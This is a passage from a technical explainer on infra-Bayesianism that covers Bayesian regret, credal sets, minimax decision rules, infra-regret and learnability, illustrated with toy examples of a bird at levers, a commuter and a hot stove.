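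Hutter proved a close forerunner, with average reward over a long life in place of discounted loss, and his short argument carries over. Let π be a policy from a family that learns the class, and let π* be the Bayes-optimal policy for the same γ. For any environment μ in the class,

ζ(μ) × Reg(π*, μ, γ) ≤ BReg(π*, ζ, γ) ≤ BReg(π, ζ, γ).

The first inequality holds because Bayesian regret is a sum of nonnegative terms, and the left side is one of them. The second holds because π* minimizes Bayesian regret. The right side tends to 0 as γ approaches 1. When the class is infinite, this follows from choosing finitely many environments that together hold all but a small share ε of the prior. The regret of π tends to 0 in each of them, and the rest contribute at most ε because regret is at most 1. Dividing by ζ(μ) shows that the regret of π* in μ also tends to 0.

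Gelb instead argues by contradiction. If the Bayes-optimal policies failed in some environment, their Bayesian regret would be larger than that of the policies that learn. Her proof takes the limit of a regret without first showing that the limit exists. The chain of inequalities avoids this small gap and also gives a bound at each γ. The bird's exploration schedule has a regret of about 0.005 at γ = 0.9999. If the six orders are equally likely, the Bayes-optimal bird's regret is then at most 6 × 0.005 = 0.03 in each of them. For an environment with a prior probability of one in a million, the same calculation gives a bound of 5,000, which is uninformative because regret cannot exceed 1. The proposition guarantees that the agent eventually learns, but learning may take extremely long in environments the agent considers unlikely.

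The prior has to be non-dogmatic because an environment with probability zero contributes nothing to Bayesian regret, so a Bayes-optimal policy can do arbitrarily badly there. If the commuter is certain that her bus line is the bad one, cycling every day is Bayes-optimal for her at every γ. If the line is actually good, her regret stays at 0.35 − 0.10 = 0.25, even though she could have found out by riding the bus for a few weeks. Kosoy's remark that Bayesian agents are dogmatic about the world's computational complexity fits this definition.

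The class has to be countable because no prior can give a positive probability to each of uncountably many environments. At most ten environments can have a probability of 1/10 or more, at most a hundred can have 1/100 or more, and so on, so only countably many can have a positive probability. A class that includes a coin of every possible bias is therefore too large for the proposition. Hutter suggests using only rational or computable probabilities, which can approximate any other probability arbitrarily closely. He adds that most of his results extend to continuous families under mild conditions.

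Learnability is the most demanding condition, and non-zero probabilities don't make up for a lack of it. Jan Leike and Hutter illustrate this in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) with AIXI, Hutter's idealised Bayesian agent, whose prior covers all computable environments. For any computable policy, they construct a prior that makes AIXI follow that policy as long as the policy's expected future rewards don't fall too close to zero. They call this a "dogmatic prior", but it is non-dogmatic in Gelb's sense, because it gives every computable environment a positive probability. The prior gives a lot of weight to environments in which any departure from the policy leads to hell, so AIXI never tests whether it is in one. Proposition 2 does not apply, because the class of all computable environments includes HeavenHell and its opposite, and so is not learnable.

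Hutter also proves that a Bayes-optimal policy is always Pareto-optimal, meaning no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in one. This result needs no assumption about traps, but it guarantees much less. If the environments are HeavenHell and its opposite, every policy is Pareto-optimal, because any change that lowers the regret in one raises it by the same amount in the other.

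### Histories as states

Most practical work on reinforcement learning describes the world in terms of states instead of histories. A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition kernel, a momentary loss function and a time discount. The transition kernel T gives the probability T(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

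Gelb proves in Proposition 3 that every environment can be modelled as an MDP with at most countably many states, even though an environment in her sense can depend on the entire past. The proof takes the histories as the states. From history h, action a leads to the longer history hao with probability μ(o | h, a), and to any other history with probability 0. The current state then contains the whole past, so the next state depends only on the current state and the action. A momentary loss that depends on the whole history also becomes a function of the state. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003) uses the same state space for AIXI.

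Using histories as states is usually a very inefficient way to describe a world. The bird's levers never change, so two states are enough, "seeds" and "no seeds". But there are six possible action-observation pairs at each step, so after ten steps there are 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, possible histories, each a separate state.

Treating histories as states also doesn't help the agent learn. Hutter shows that an agent can learn any countable class of *ergodic* MDPs with finitely many states, where ergodic means that some policy visits every state infinitely often with probability 1. In a life of m steps, the agent acts at random for about m^(2/3) steps to estimate the transition probabilities, then does what would be best if its estimates were right. Its average reward per step falls short of the optimum by at most a constant times m^(−1/3). In a life of a million steps, it would explore for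 about 10,000 steps and fall short by at most a hundredth of that constant. This method only works if the agent can return to a state and try something else there. When the states are histories, each step makes the history longer, so the agent never visits the same state twice.

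## What is a credal set, and how does an agent decide with one?

In the classical theory, every hypothesis gives a definite probability to every observation. The commuter could think "late one day in ten" or "late one day in two", but not "somewhere between the two, in a pattern I can't work out". Gelb's third post gives the agent looser hypotheses, each of which allows a set of probability distributions. The agent does not assign probabilities to the distributions in that set. Gelb uses *credal sets*, which are closed, convex sets of distributions.

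### Closed and convex

If an experiment has two possible outcomes, 0 and 1, the probability a of outcome 0 determines the whole distribution, so a set of distributions corresponds to a set of numbers between 0 and 1.

A set is *closed* if it contains all its limit points. The numbers strictly between 0 and 1 do not form a closed set, because 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on approach 0, which is not in the set. An agent that plans for the worst case needs closed sets. Suppose it loses 1 if outcome 1 occurs and nothing otherwise, so its expected loss is the probability of outcome 1, which is 1 − a. If a can be any number strictly between 0 and 1, the expected loss can get arbitrarily close to 1 but never reach it, so no distribution in the set is the worst. Gelb proves that a credal set always has a worst member if the loss is continuous.

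A set is *convex* if it contains every mixture of its members. The values of a from 0 to 1/4 form a credal set, and so do those from 3/4 to 1. The two intervals together are closed but not convex. Tossing a fair coin to choose between a = 1/4 and a = 3/4, then sampling from the chosen distribution, gives an equal mixture of the two. Outcome 0 then has probability 1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 3/4 = 1/2, which lies in neither interval.

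With two outcomes, the non-empty credal sets are the closed intervals, including single points. With three outcomes, the distributions form a triangle, and a credal set can be any closed convex region of it, such as a segment, a smaller triangle or a disc.

Gelb argues that an agent that considers several distributions possible, without a view on which is likelier, should also consider their mixtures possible. She adds that the mixtures don't affect the decision rule she adopts. The expected loss under a mixture is a weighted average of the expected losses under its components, so it can't exceed the largest of them, and the worst-case expected loss stays the same.

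The argument from possibility is open to doubt. Suppose an agent knows that two coins have the same probability of landing heads, either 1/4 or 3/4, and that their tosses are independent. Under an equal mixture of the two cases, each coin lands heads with probability 1/2, but both do so with probability 1/2 × 1/16 + 1/2 × 9/16 = 5/16, rather than the 1/4 that independence would require. Convexity would therefore force an agent that is certain of independence to admit distributions that violate it. Philosophers who reject convexity often use examples like this one. These examples don't affect Gelb's point about the decision rule, which is enough for her purposes.

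### Uncertainty without probabilities

The economist Frank Knight wrote of "unmeasurable uncertainty" in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), and *Knightian uncertainty* now means being uncertain without assigning probabilities. Gelb distinguishes it from having a probability but little confidence in it. Someone who considers every possible mix of red and black balls in an urn equally likely gives red a probability of ½, even if she has little confidence in that number, while someone with Knightian uncertainty about the urn assigns no probability to red.

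Daniel Ellsberg made the urn famous in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). One urn holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions, and another holds 50 of each. Many people would rather bet on the 50–50 urn, whichever colour they are given. No single probability distribution explains this. If they prefer the known urn when betting on red, they must give red a probability below ½ in the unknown one. By the same reasoning, they must also give black less than ½, but the two probabilities have to add up to 1. A set of distributions with a worst-case rule explains the choice, since the worst-case chance of winning is 0 in the unknown urn and ½ in the known one.

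Statisticians and philosophers developed such sets into the theory of imprecise probability. *When Do Credal Sets Stabilize?* (2025), which studies what happens when a learner repeatedly updates a credal set, credits the closed, convex version to the philosopher Isaac Levi and the statistician Peter Walley. The infra-Bayesian posts of 2020 call the same objects "crisp infradistributions".

Gelb modifies Ellsberg's unknown urn by telling an observer that it holds at most 25 red balls. There are 26 possible contents, from 0 to 25 red balls, and together with their mixtures they give every probability of red from 0 to 1/4. Suppose the observer must guess the colour of the next ball and loses 1 if she is wrong. If she guesses black, her expected loss is the probability of red, which is at most 1/4. If she guesses red, her expected loss is the probability of black, which could be 1. She therefore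 guesses black.

| What she knows | Probability of red | Worst-case loss, guessing red | Worst-case loss, guessing black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| At most 25 red balls | 0 to 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Between 40 and 70 red balls | 0.4 to 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Exactly 25 red balls | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Guessing black has the same worst-case loss whether the observer knows that exactly 25 balls are red or only that at most 25 are. A Bayesian who considered the 26 possible contents equally likely would give red a probability of 0.125. If both could decline to guess for a fixed loss of 0.2, the Bayesian would still guess black, but the worst-case observer would decline.

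### From sets of distributions to laws

The urn example doesn't include the agent's actions. To add them, Gelb starts from the *probability kernel*, a function that takes an element of one set and gives a probability distribution over another. For example, an image classifier takes an image and gives probabilities for the possible labels. A *crisp infrakernel* is a continuous function that gives a credal set instead of a single distribution.

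In her example, the inputs are three people, William, Carl and Amalie, and the outcomes are 0, 1 and 2 cats. William certainly has two cats, so his credal set contains one distribution, which gives 2 a probability of 1. Carl certainly does not have two cats, so his set contains every distribution that gives 2 a probability of 0. These form one edge of the triangle of all distributions over the three outcomes. Nothing is known about Amalie's cats, so her set is the whole triangle. Continuity is automatic because there are only three inputs.

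A hypothesis in infra-Bayesianism is an infrakernel that takes a policy as input. A set of environments defines a *crisp causal law* Λ, which maps each policy π to a credal set Λ(π). This credal set consists of the distributions over destinies that π produces in those environments, along with their mixtures and limit points.

Gelb computes the first step of a small law. The agent has actions a₀ and a₁, the observations are o₀ and o₁, and the policy starts with a₀. In the first environment, a₀ leads to o₀ with probability 1/12, and in the second it always leads to o₀. Under this policy, the probabilities of the histories a₀o₀, a₀o₁, a₁o₀ and a₁o₁ are (1/12, 11/12, 0, 0) in the first environment and (1, 0, 0, 0) in the second. The last two numbers are zero because the policy never starts with a₁. The law maps the policy to the line segment between these two points, so the probability of o₀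 can be anything from 1/12 to 1. If the agent loses 1 when it sees o₁, its worst-case expected loss is 11/12.

Gelb also proves that every crisp causal law is continuous, meaning that similar policies receive similar credal sets. She compares credal sets by the Hausdorff distance, which is the greatest distance from a member of either set to the nearest member of the other. For example, the Hausdorff distance between the intervals [0, 1/4] and [0, 1/2] is 1/4.

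The Hausdorff distance depends on how one measures the distance between single distributions, and the post and its proof section use different metrics. The post uses total variation, under which the result would be false. For example, the policies "always a₀" and "a₀ for 1,000 steps, then a₁" never produce the same destiny, so their distributions are at the maximum total-variation distance of 1, and would be even if the switch came after a million steps. The proof uses the Kantorovich–Rubinstein metric, which also depends on how close the destinies are to one another. Two destinies that first differ at step t are γᵗ apart, so at γ = 0.99 the two policies' distributions are less than 0.00005 apart. The result holds under this metric. Together with the compactness of the set of policies, it implies that every law has a policy with the smallest worst-case loss.

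### Why the policies are deterministic

From this point on, Gelb allows only deterministic policies. An agent can still randomise, but only through the environment. Its action is to consult a particular random number generator, and it then observes which of the original actions the generator picked and what followed. If the three-lever bird wants to choose between Levers 1 and 2 by a fair toss, its action is "use the fair coin", and it might observe "Lever 2, no seeds".

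This makes the generator part of what a hypothesis describes. One law can treat the coin as fair and private, while another can allow it to be biased, insecure or controlled by the environment. A theory with stochastic policies would assume that the agent has a source of randomness the environment cannot access. Gelb considers this a poor assumption for an agent that is part of the world it acts in, and it also rules out predictors that foresee the coin.

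The assumption would matter little in the classical theory, because randomising never beats the best deterministic policy there. But randomising can greatly improve the worst case, as it would for Ingrid if she chose her bets against Omega by flipping a private coin. With deterministic policies, an agent gets the benefit of a coin only if the coin is secure under its hypothesis.

The drawback is a larger set of actions. With two original actions, there is a generator for every probability between 0 and 1, so there are infinitely many new actions. Gelb notes that this is usually not a problem if the set of actions is compact.

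### The minimax rule

The agent now needs a way to choose a policy. Gelb defines the expected loss of π under a law Λ as the largest expected total loss over the distributions in Λ(π). The *minimax rule* is to choose the policy for which this number is smallest, which gives a loss of

min over π of (max over P in Λ(π) of E_P[L]),

where E_P[L] is the expected total loss L under the distribution P. If the law comes from a single environment, the maximum is over one distribution, and the rule reduces to minimising expected loss in the ordinary way.

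The worst case here is the worst *expected* loss, not the worst possible outcome. Suppose one bus is late one day in ten and another is late nine days in ten. Either could be late tomorrow, so an agent that only tried to avoid the worst outcome would consider them equally bad. Under Gelb's rule, if a late bus counts as a loss of 1, their expected losses are 0.1 and 0.9.

Gelb points out that an agent with Knightian uncertainty over a set can't minimise its expected loss, because it has no probabilities with which to average over the set. The agent needs another rule, and several would work. Gelb chooses minimax mainly because alignment researchers want guarantees about an AI's behaviour that hold even in the worst case. If the true environment is one of those that generate the law, the policy's true expected loss can't exceed its worst-case loss.

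The commuter can use such a guarantee to deal with the roadworks. Suppose her law contains every environment in which the bus is late at most three times in any ten consecutive rides, whatever the pattern. If she takes the bus every day, her worst-case loss at γ = 0.99 is about 0.31, which occurs when the late rides come at the start of each ten. This is below the bicycle's 0.35, so she can choose the bus on this guarantee without knowing anything about the timetable of the roadworks.

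A reader of the 2020 posts saw nothing in the theory that required worst-case reasoning, and suspected that best-case reasoning would give the same results. Kosoy replied that only worst-case reasoning gives guarantees of this kind. An agent that assumed the best case would know only that its loss could be as low as some number, which doesn't limit how high the loss could be.

Gelb also says that other decision rules can be reduced to minimax, and that an agent can learn natural classes of laws under minimax. In the same exchange, Kosoy mentioned an unpublished theorem that virtually any guarantee one might want can be written in infra-Bayesian form. Appel later gave a result of this type. Suppose a function assigns a value to getting a given expected utility in a given environment, and the agent wants the policy whose worst-case value is highest. Under some conditions on the function's derivatives,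 the ordinary worst-case rule picks the same policy when applied to a suitable infra-Bayesian hypothesis. So a researcher who prefers another rule of this form can often keep minimax and change the hypothesis. The result doesn't determine which hypotheses an agent should have.

### Is it too timid?

Another reader pointed out that in the worst case he might have a stroke in the next few seconds and die, but he does not choose his plans by how well they do in that event. A similar worry was about an agent playing a gambling machine when a meteor might come through the ceiling at any moment. If the agent always assumes the meteor will hit, nothing it does seems to matter.

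Appel answered that an infra-Bayesian agent can have ordinary probabilities over several sets, with Knightian uncertainty only inside each one. For example, the three-lever bird might give probability 0.95 to the hypothesis that the levers work as usual and 0.05 to the hypothesis that anything could happen. Under the second hypothesis, the worst-case loss is 1 whatever the bird does.

| Lever | Loss if the levers work as usual | Worst-case loss if anything could happen | Weighted loss |
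|---|---|---|---|
| Lever 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.145 |
| Lever 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.525 |
| Lever 3 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.715 |

The meteor adds 0.05 to every row, so it doesn't affect the choice. If the bird instead put both possibilities into one credal set, every lever would score 1, so the bird would have no reason to prefer any of them.

The reader who had raised the meteor replied that some actions, such as saying tearful goodbyes, are still worth taking when it is coming. Appel agreed that an agent with full Knightian uncertainty about the meteor would spend a lot of time on such actions. An agent with ordinary uncertainty would take them only if they did little harm in the normal case. If the meteor has probability 0.05 and goodbyes reduce the loss in that case from 1 to 0.9, they reduce the expected loss by 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, so the agent says them only if they add less than about 0.0053 to its loss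 in the normal case. A third reader worried that the agent would destroy resources to keep a hostile world from using them, and Appel answered with a similar calculation. The agent acts normally if the probability of the normal case times what the agent would lose there by destroying resources is greater than the probability of the hostile world times what it would gain there.

These answers are convincing but limited, because they make the agent's caution depend on its prior over laws. The meteor hypothesis is harmless because another hypothesis is narrow enough to be useful and has most of the probability.

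Kosoy observed that an agent with a single credal set, and with utility linear in money, can always do best by betting either as much as it can or nothing. Suppose it thinks that the next binary digit is 1 with a probability between 0.49 and 0.70, and someone offers it a bet at even odds. Many people would stake a little on 1, but the agent stakes nothing, because its worst-case expectation is a loss of two cents for each dollar staked. A smaller stake would only reduce the loss in proportion. Appel again appealed to the agent's other hypotheses. If one of them predicts the digits more precisely, the agent would probably bet on the digits occasionally and stop if it kept losing.

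### Minimising regret instead

The best-known alternative is to minimise the largest regret over the set, and the two rules can lead to different choices. Suppose the commuter knows only that the bus is late with a fixed probability between 0.1 and 0.5.

| | Loss if late one day in ten | Loss if late one day in two | Worst-case loss | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
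| Bicycle | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.25 |

She cycles if she minimises her worst-case loss, and she takes the bus if she minimises her worst-case regret. Choosing by regret seems less timid here, since her loss on the bus is at most 0.15 higher than on the bicycle and could be 0.25 lower.

However, minimising worst-case regret has a well-known defect, which is that a new option can change the agent's choice between the existing ones even if she never takes it. Suppose a tram opens, with a loss of 0.6 if the bus line is good and 0 if it is bad. The worst-case regrets of the bus and the bicycle rise to 0.50 and 0.35, and the tram's is 0.50, so the commuter switches from the bus to the bicycle. If she minimises her worst-case loss instead, she cycles both before and after the tram opens.

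The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Samantha Leung developed a version of the regret rule that gives each distribution in the set a weight. A reader of Gelb's last post noticed that each weighted distribution corresponds to a single element of a supracontribution, the more general kind of set Gelb introduces there, and asked whether the theories were connected. Kosoy replied that the decision rules differ and that minimising regret against a set of distributions doesn't work very well with learning. The closest problem is the adversarial bandit, in which an opponent sets the loss of each lever at every step and the learner tries to do nearly as well as the best fixed lever. Kosoy said that learning in this sense is statistically intractable in Markov decision processes, where actions also change the state. She added that even the bandit version tacitly assumes that the opponent is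 oblivious to what the learner does. Without that assumption, the learner can't tell from a lever's past losses what would have happened if it had always used that lever.

This gives researchers who want to prove theorems about learning a reason to prefer minimax, but it matters less to a person who has to make one decision. The dispute is also partly about how the problem is formulated. Regret is loss minus a fixed amount for each environment. Kosoy pointed out that if a hypothesis may depend on the loss function, one can therefore build the subtraction into the hypothesis and then use the ordinary worst-case rule.

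### Maximin among the philosophers

Philosophers usually count gains instead of losses, so they call the same rule *maximin*. The main argument for it comes from Gilboa and Schmeidler, who proved in 1989 that an agent whose preferences satisfy a short list of axioms acts as if it had a closed, convex set of distributions and maximised its worst-case expected utility. A critic can accept the theorem and still reject its most distinctive axiom, that an agent indifferent between two gambles likes a blend of them at least as much as either one. For someone who knows nothing about Ellsberg's urn, a dollar on red and a dollar on black are equally attractive, but fifty cents on each is safer than either.

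Levi allowed an agent to choose any option that is best under at least one distribution in its set, and used maximin only to decide among those options. Walley's rule is more permissive, and excludes an option only if some other option is better under every distribution. Under Levi's rule, convexity can change which options are permitted. Take the two intervals [0, 1/4] and [3/4, 1] again, with a loss of 1 for a wrong guess, and let the agent decline to guess for a loss of 0.4. Declining is not best under any distribution in the two intervals, but it is best under the mixture ½. Levi's rule therefore permits declining only if the set includes the mixtures, while the minimax agent declines in either case.

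The permissive rules often allow more than one choice. Both let the commuter with a range from 0.1 to 0.5 take either the bus or the bicycle. Maximin gives every policy a single number, which Gelb needs to define regret and learning for sets.

Other objections concern decisions made in sequence. The philosopher Adam Elga, in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010), imagines someone offered two bets on a hypothesis H, one after the other. The first loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 otherwise, and the second wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 otherwise. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5. But an agent that knows nothing about H and considers each bet separately refuses both, because each has a worst case of −$10. Gelb's agent avoids this mistake if it knows both bets are coming, because it compares whole policies and "take both" has a worst case of +$5.

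Information can also seem to make an agent worse off. Someone tosses a fair coin out of sight and draws a ball from the unknown urn. The agent can bet on heads, to win $1.10 or lose $1, with an expected gain of five cents. Before it bets, a helper says whether the coin and the ball "match", which means heads with red or tails with black. If q is the unknown probability of red, Bayes's rule gives heads a probability of q after a match and 1 − q otherwise. An agent that updates every distribution in its set therefore goes from a probability of exactly ½ for heads to complete ignorance, whichever answer it hears. Statisticians call this *dilation*. The agent then refuses the bet, so it would have paid up to five cents not to hear the answer.

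Choosing a policy in advance again solves the problem. "Bet on heads regardless of what the helper says" gains five cents on average, whatever the value of q. "Bet only if they match" has a worst case of −$0.50, when the urn holds no red balls. The agent therefore does best by planning to ignore the helper and keeping to that plan.

An agent that revises its beliefs as it goes needs an update rule that leads to the same choices as a policy chosen in advance. According to a reply to a reader in the discussion of *Belief functions and decision theory*, one of the 2020 posts, the infra-Bayesian update differs from updating every distribution in the set, and the result is generally no longer a credal set. After hearing "match", the agent must also keep track of what it stood to gain or lose if the answer had been "no match", which a plain set of distributions cannot record. Gelb uses only credal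 sets in her third post for mathematical simplicity, according to the overview of *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*. She can do so because her agent chooses a complete policy before it observes anything.

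## What does it mean to learn a hypothesis that is itself a set?

The minimax rule gives an agent a policy if the agent is sure of one crisp causal law. If it has several laws and doesn't know which of them fits its world, it needs to learn. Gelb measures how well it learns as the classical theory does, but with laws in place of environments.

The *regret* of a policy π under a law Λ is

Reg(π, Λ) = E_Λ(π)[L] − min over π′ of E_Λ(π′)[L],

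where E_Λ(π)[L] is the largest expected total loss over the distributions in Λ(π). The first term is the loss that π can guarantee under the law, and the second is the best guarantee any policy could give. For a law with a single environment, this is classical regret.

Regret under a law compares the agent with someone who knows only the law, whereas the worst-case regret used in Halpern and Leung's rule compares the agent with someone who knows the true environment. The commuter knows only that her bus is late with a fixed probability between 0.1 and 0.5. For her, cycling has a worst-case regret of 0.25 but zero regret under the law, since no policy can guarantee her a loss below 0.35.

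The other definitions follow the ones in *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* line by line.

| | Classical theory | Infra-Bayesian theory |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | An environment μ | A crisp causal law Λ |
| Expected loss of π | Average loss in μ | Largest average loss over Λ(π) |
| Regret of π | Its expected loss minus the lowest possible in μ | Its expected loss minus the lowest possible under Λ |
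| Regret under a prior | Bayesian regret, the weighted average over environments | Infra-regret, the weighted average over laws |
| Best policy for a prior | Bayes-optimal | Infra-Bayes-optimal |
| Learnable class | Some family of policies has regret tending to 0 in every environment as γ → 1 | Some family of policies has regret tending to 0 under every law as γ → 1 |

An *infra-Bayes-optimal* policy minimises the average of its worst-case losses under each law, weighted by the prior, and therefore also minimises infra-regret. The worst case may be quite different from one law to another.

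### Why an optimal policy exists

Gelb uses the same approach as the classical theory to prove that an infra-Bayes-optimal policy exists, showing that the agent minimises a continuous function on a compact space.

Crisp causal laws are continuous in the Hausdorff distance, so two policies that agree for a long time have nearly the same credal set. Gelb has to show that their worst-case losses are also close. Suppose the policies π₁, π₂, … converge to π. Every distribution in Λ(π), including the worst one, is a limit of distributions in the sets Λ(πₙ), so the worst-case losses of the πₙ can't converge to a value below that of π. They can't converge to a value above it because any sequence of worst distributions from the sets Λ(πₙ) has a subsequence that converges to a member of Λ(π). The weighted average of the worst-case losses over laws is therefore continuous too, and it attains its minimum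 because the space of policies is compact.

The post describes the set of deterministic policies as a subset of a product space. A reader questioned this because two policies that differ only on histories their own actions rule out are the same policy. The reply agreed that the set is a quotient, in which such policies count as one. A quotient of a compact space is compact, so the theorem still holds.

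### Two levers and two laws

Suppose Gelb's bird has two levers and loses 1 whenever no seeds come out. It has two hypotheses, laws X and Y. Under law X, lever 1 fails with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3, and lever 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. Law Y swaps these intervals. The probabilities may change at every step within their intervals, in any pattern and in response to anything the bird has done. Saying that "nature" chooses them to hurt the bird is just a convenient way to describe the maximum in the definition.

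Under law X, always using lever 1 has a worst-case loss of 0.3, which occurs when nature keeps lever 1's probability at 0.3 throughout. No policy can guarantee a lower loss, because nature can hold the two levers' probabilities at 0.3 and 0.6. Always using lever 1 therefore has a regret of 0 under X, and of 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 under Y. With a prior of one half on each law, its infra-regret is 0.15 at every γ.

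The bird does better if it alternates between the levers until it has tried each one n times, and then stays with the one that failed less often. While exploring, it loses at most about 0.15 per step on average compared with the better lever's ceiling. Under X, the bird is most likely to be misled if nature holds lever 1 at 0.3 and lever 2 at 0.4 while it explores. Even then, by a standard inequality for sums of random variables, the probability that lever 1 fails at least as often as lever 2 is at most e^(−n/100). If the bird chooses wrongly, it loses at most 0.3 more per step from then on. Its regret under either law is therefore at most about 0.15w + 0.3e^(−n/100), where w is the exploring steps' share of the total weight.

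| γ | Tries per lever | Weight of exploration | Regret at most about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9999 | 500 | 9.5% | 0.016 |
| 0.99999 | 1,000 | 2.0% | 0.003 |
| 0.999999 | 1,500 | 0.3% | 0.0005 |

The regret tends to zero under both laws, so the class of X and Y is learnable.

Committing permanently to one lever is safe here only because the intervals don't overlap. Suppose law X instead allowed lever 1 to fail with a probability between 0.1 and 0.5. Nature could set the failure probabilities to 0.5 for lever 1 and 0.4 for lever 2 while the bird explored, then raise lever 2's to 0.6 forever once the bird committed to it. The bird would then lose an average of 0.6 a step, when always pulling lever 1 would have guaranteed an average loss of at most 0.5.

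A policy that keeps monitoring its losses avoids this. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, a 2023 explainer, gives the general version. The agent plays the lever with the lowest average loss so far and retries the others less and less often, but without ever stopping. A bird following this policy returns to lever 1 once lever 2's average rises above 0.5. Nature can make a lever look good only by letting the bird do well on it for a while, so the bird's overall average loss ends up no higher than the best guarantee. The explainer concludes that every class of such laws, which it calls infra-bandits, is learnable. It also reports a theorem of Kosoy's for worlds with finitely many hidden states, which holds if the agent can always get from any state to any other, whatever nature does. This condition excludes traps, which are as much an obstacle here as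 in the classical theory.

### What the bird never learns

After enough tries, the bird behaves as it should if it knew which lever has the lower ceiling. It doesn't need to find out anything more to have learned X and Y in Gelb's sense. For example, lever 1 might fail one time in ten on even steps and three times in ten on odd ones, and the bird wouldn't need to notice the difference.

With only two levers, this ignorance is harmless because lever 1 is always better under X. It can do harm if there is a third lever whose failure rate is always 0.25. Lever 3 is then the best choice under both laws, because the lowest failure rate that either of the other levers can guarantee is 0.3. A bird that always chooses lever 3 has zero regret under both laws without having learned anything. If lever 1's true failure rate is 0.1, the bird loses an average of 0.15 per step by not choosing it, for the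 rest of its life.

The bird has to look for such a lever only if the class includes a narrower law. Let law Z be the same as X except that lever 1 fails with a probability between 0.1 and 0.15. Under Z, staying with lever 3 has a regret of 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.10, so any family of policies that learns all three laws has to try lever 1 and stay with it if it does well. Such a family exists because these are still infra-bandits.

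The designer of the class therefore decides what the agent has to learn. The agent must distinguish between laws that require different policies, but it can ignore differences within a law. In an extreme case, this makes learning trivial. HeavenHell and its opposite are not learnable as two hypotheses, but if the designer puts both environments into a single law, every deterministic policy has a worst-case loss of 1. The lowest loss that any policy can guarantee is then 1, so every policy has zero regret and the class is learnable, although the agent is no safer than before. A proof of learnability is therefore of little use without knowing how low a loss the agent can guarantee under the laws in the class.

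In return, the bird gets the same kind of guarantee as the commuter with the roadworks, without knowing in advance which law holds. If the true environment keeps both levers within the limits of X, the bird's expected loss is at most its worst-case loss under X, which tends to 0.3. The true environment can be arbitrarily complex and need not be a hypothesis itself, as long as some hypothesis contains it.

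### How far the guarantee reaches

*Performance guarantees* tests this promise with an agent that can touch a hot stove. Touching it adds 0.2 to the agent's loss and has no other effect. Bad weather adds 0.8, and good weather adds nothing. All the agent's hypotheses agree that the stove doesn't influence the weather, so the agent should never touch the stove. But one possible policy is to touch it every day for as long as the weather strictly alternates between good and bad, and never again once the pattern breaks.

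A classical learner whose hypotheses all give bad weather a fixed probability can follow this policy with almost no regret, because under each hypothesis the pattern soon breaks. But if the weather does alternate, the learner burns its hand every day. Replacing the fixed probabilities with intervals doesn't help. If the probability of bad weather is at most, say, 0.9 each day, the pattern still can't last long. If it can be as high as 1, the pattern could last, but the agent would then lose only 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.2 = 0.6 a day, compared with 0.8 under constant bad weather. The worst case is therefore constant bad weather, in which the agent keeps its hand off the stove, so the regret doesn't reflect the flaw in the policy.

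Laws that fix part of a pattern do help. Suppose the weather is good on days whose number is divisible by a square larger than 1 (4, 8, 9, 12 and so on) and bad on the other 61 per cent or so. No environment with finitely many states produces this sequence, so a classical learner that has only such environments can have a policy that touches the stove whenever it sees the sequence. An infra-Bayesian agent may have the simple law "the weather is good on every fourth and every ninth day", which leaves the other days open. If it never touches the stove, its worst-case loss under this law is 2/3 × 0.8, or about 0.53. If it touches the stove as long as the weather follows the full pattern, the weather can keep following it, and the loss is then 0.61 × 0.8 + 0.2, or about 0.69. The regret is about 0.15 and doesn't shrink, so an agent that learns this law can't have that policy.

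The agent therefore keeps its guarantees when one of its laws accounts for most of the good things that happen to it. Otherwise, it can lose them when good things happen that no law in its class explains. The explainer describes the general guarantees for infra-Bayesian learners so far as "pretty weak", though still better than the classical ones.

A commenter replied that natural learning algorithms would not behave like this. One common kind picks a hypothesis that is plausible given the evidence and follows the best policy for it, so it would touch the stove only if some plausible hypothesis made that worthwhile. The commenter accepted that low regret alone doesn't rule the behaviour out, and looked for a stronger requirement that would. They proposed that the agent should converge to a policy that stays optimal when a little noise is added to the true law, but soon withdrew this because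 two laws can be true at once, as X and Z are, and there may be no policy that is optimal for both. The tentative conclusion was that an agent with a rich enough prior may sometimes have to touch the stove, since it can never exclude every way in which touching might help. This justifies occasional experiments, but not touching the stove every day because of the weather.

### Optimal policies learn

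Gelb's post ends with the counterpart of the classical result about Bayes-optimal agents. If a countable class of laws is learnable and a prior gives each law a nonzero probability, then the infra-Bayes-optimal policies for that prior learn the class.

The short argument from the classical case works again, with infra-regret (IBReg) in place of Bayesian regret. If π comes from a family that learns the class, and π* is the infra-Bayes-optimal policy for the prior ζ at the same γ, then for any law Λ in the class,

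ζ(Λ) × Reg(π*, Λ) ≤ IBReg(π*, ζ) ≤ IBReg(π, ζ).

The right side tends to 0 for the same reason as before, and dividing by ζ(Λ) shows that π* has vanishing regret under Λ.

Suppose the two-lever bird gives law X a probability of 0.9 and law Y 0.1. At γ = 0.99999, exploring and then committing has regret of at most about 0.003 under either law, so its infra-regret is also at most 0.003. The infra-Bayes-optimal bird therefore has regret of at most about 0.0033 under X and 0.03 under Y.

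Gelb proves the proposition by contraposition, with the same small gap about limits as in the *Proof Section to an Introduction to Reinforcement Learning*. *Performance guarantees* uses the direct argument, which doesn't depend on what is inside a law. It requires only that regret lies between 0 and 1 and that the optimal policy minimises average regret. This explains why the classical proof carries over easily and why the proposition can't be used to determine which classes are learnable.

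### Why put probabilities on laws?

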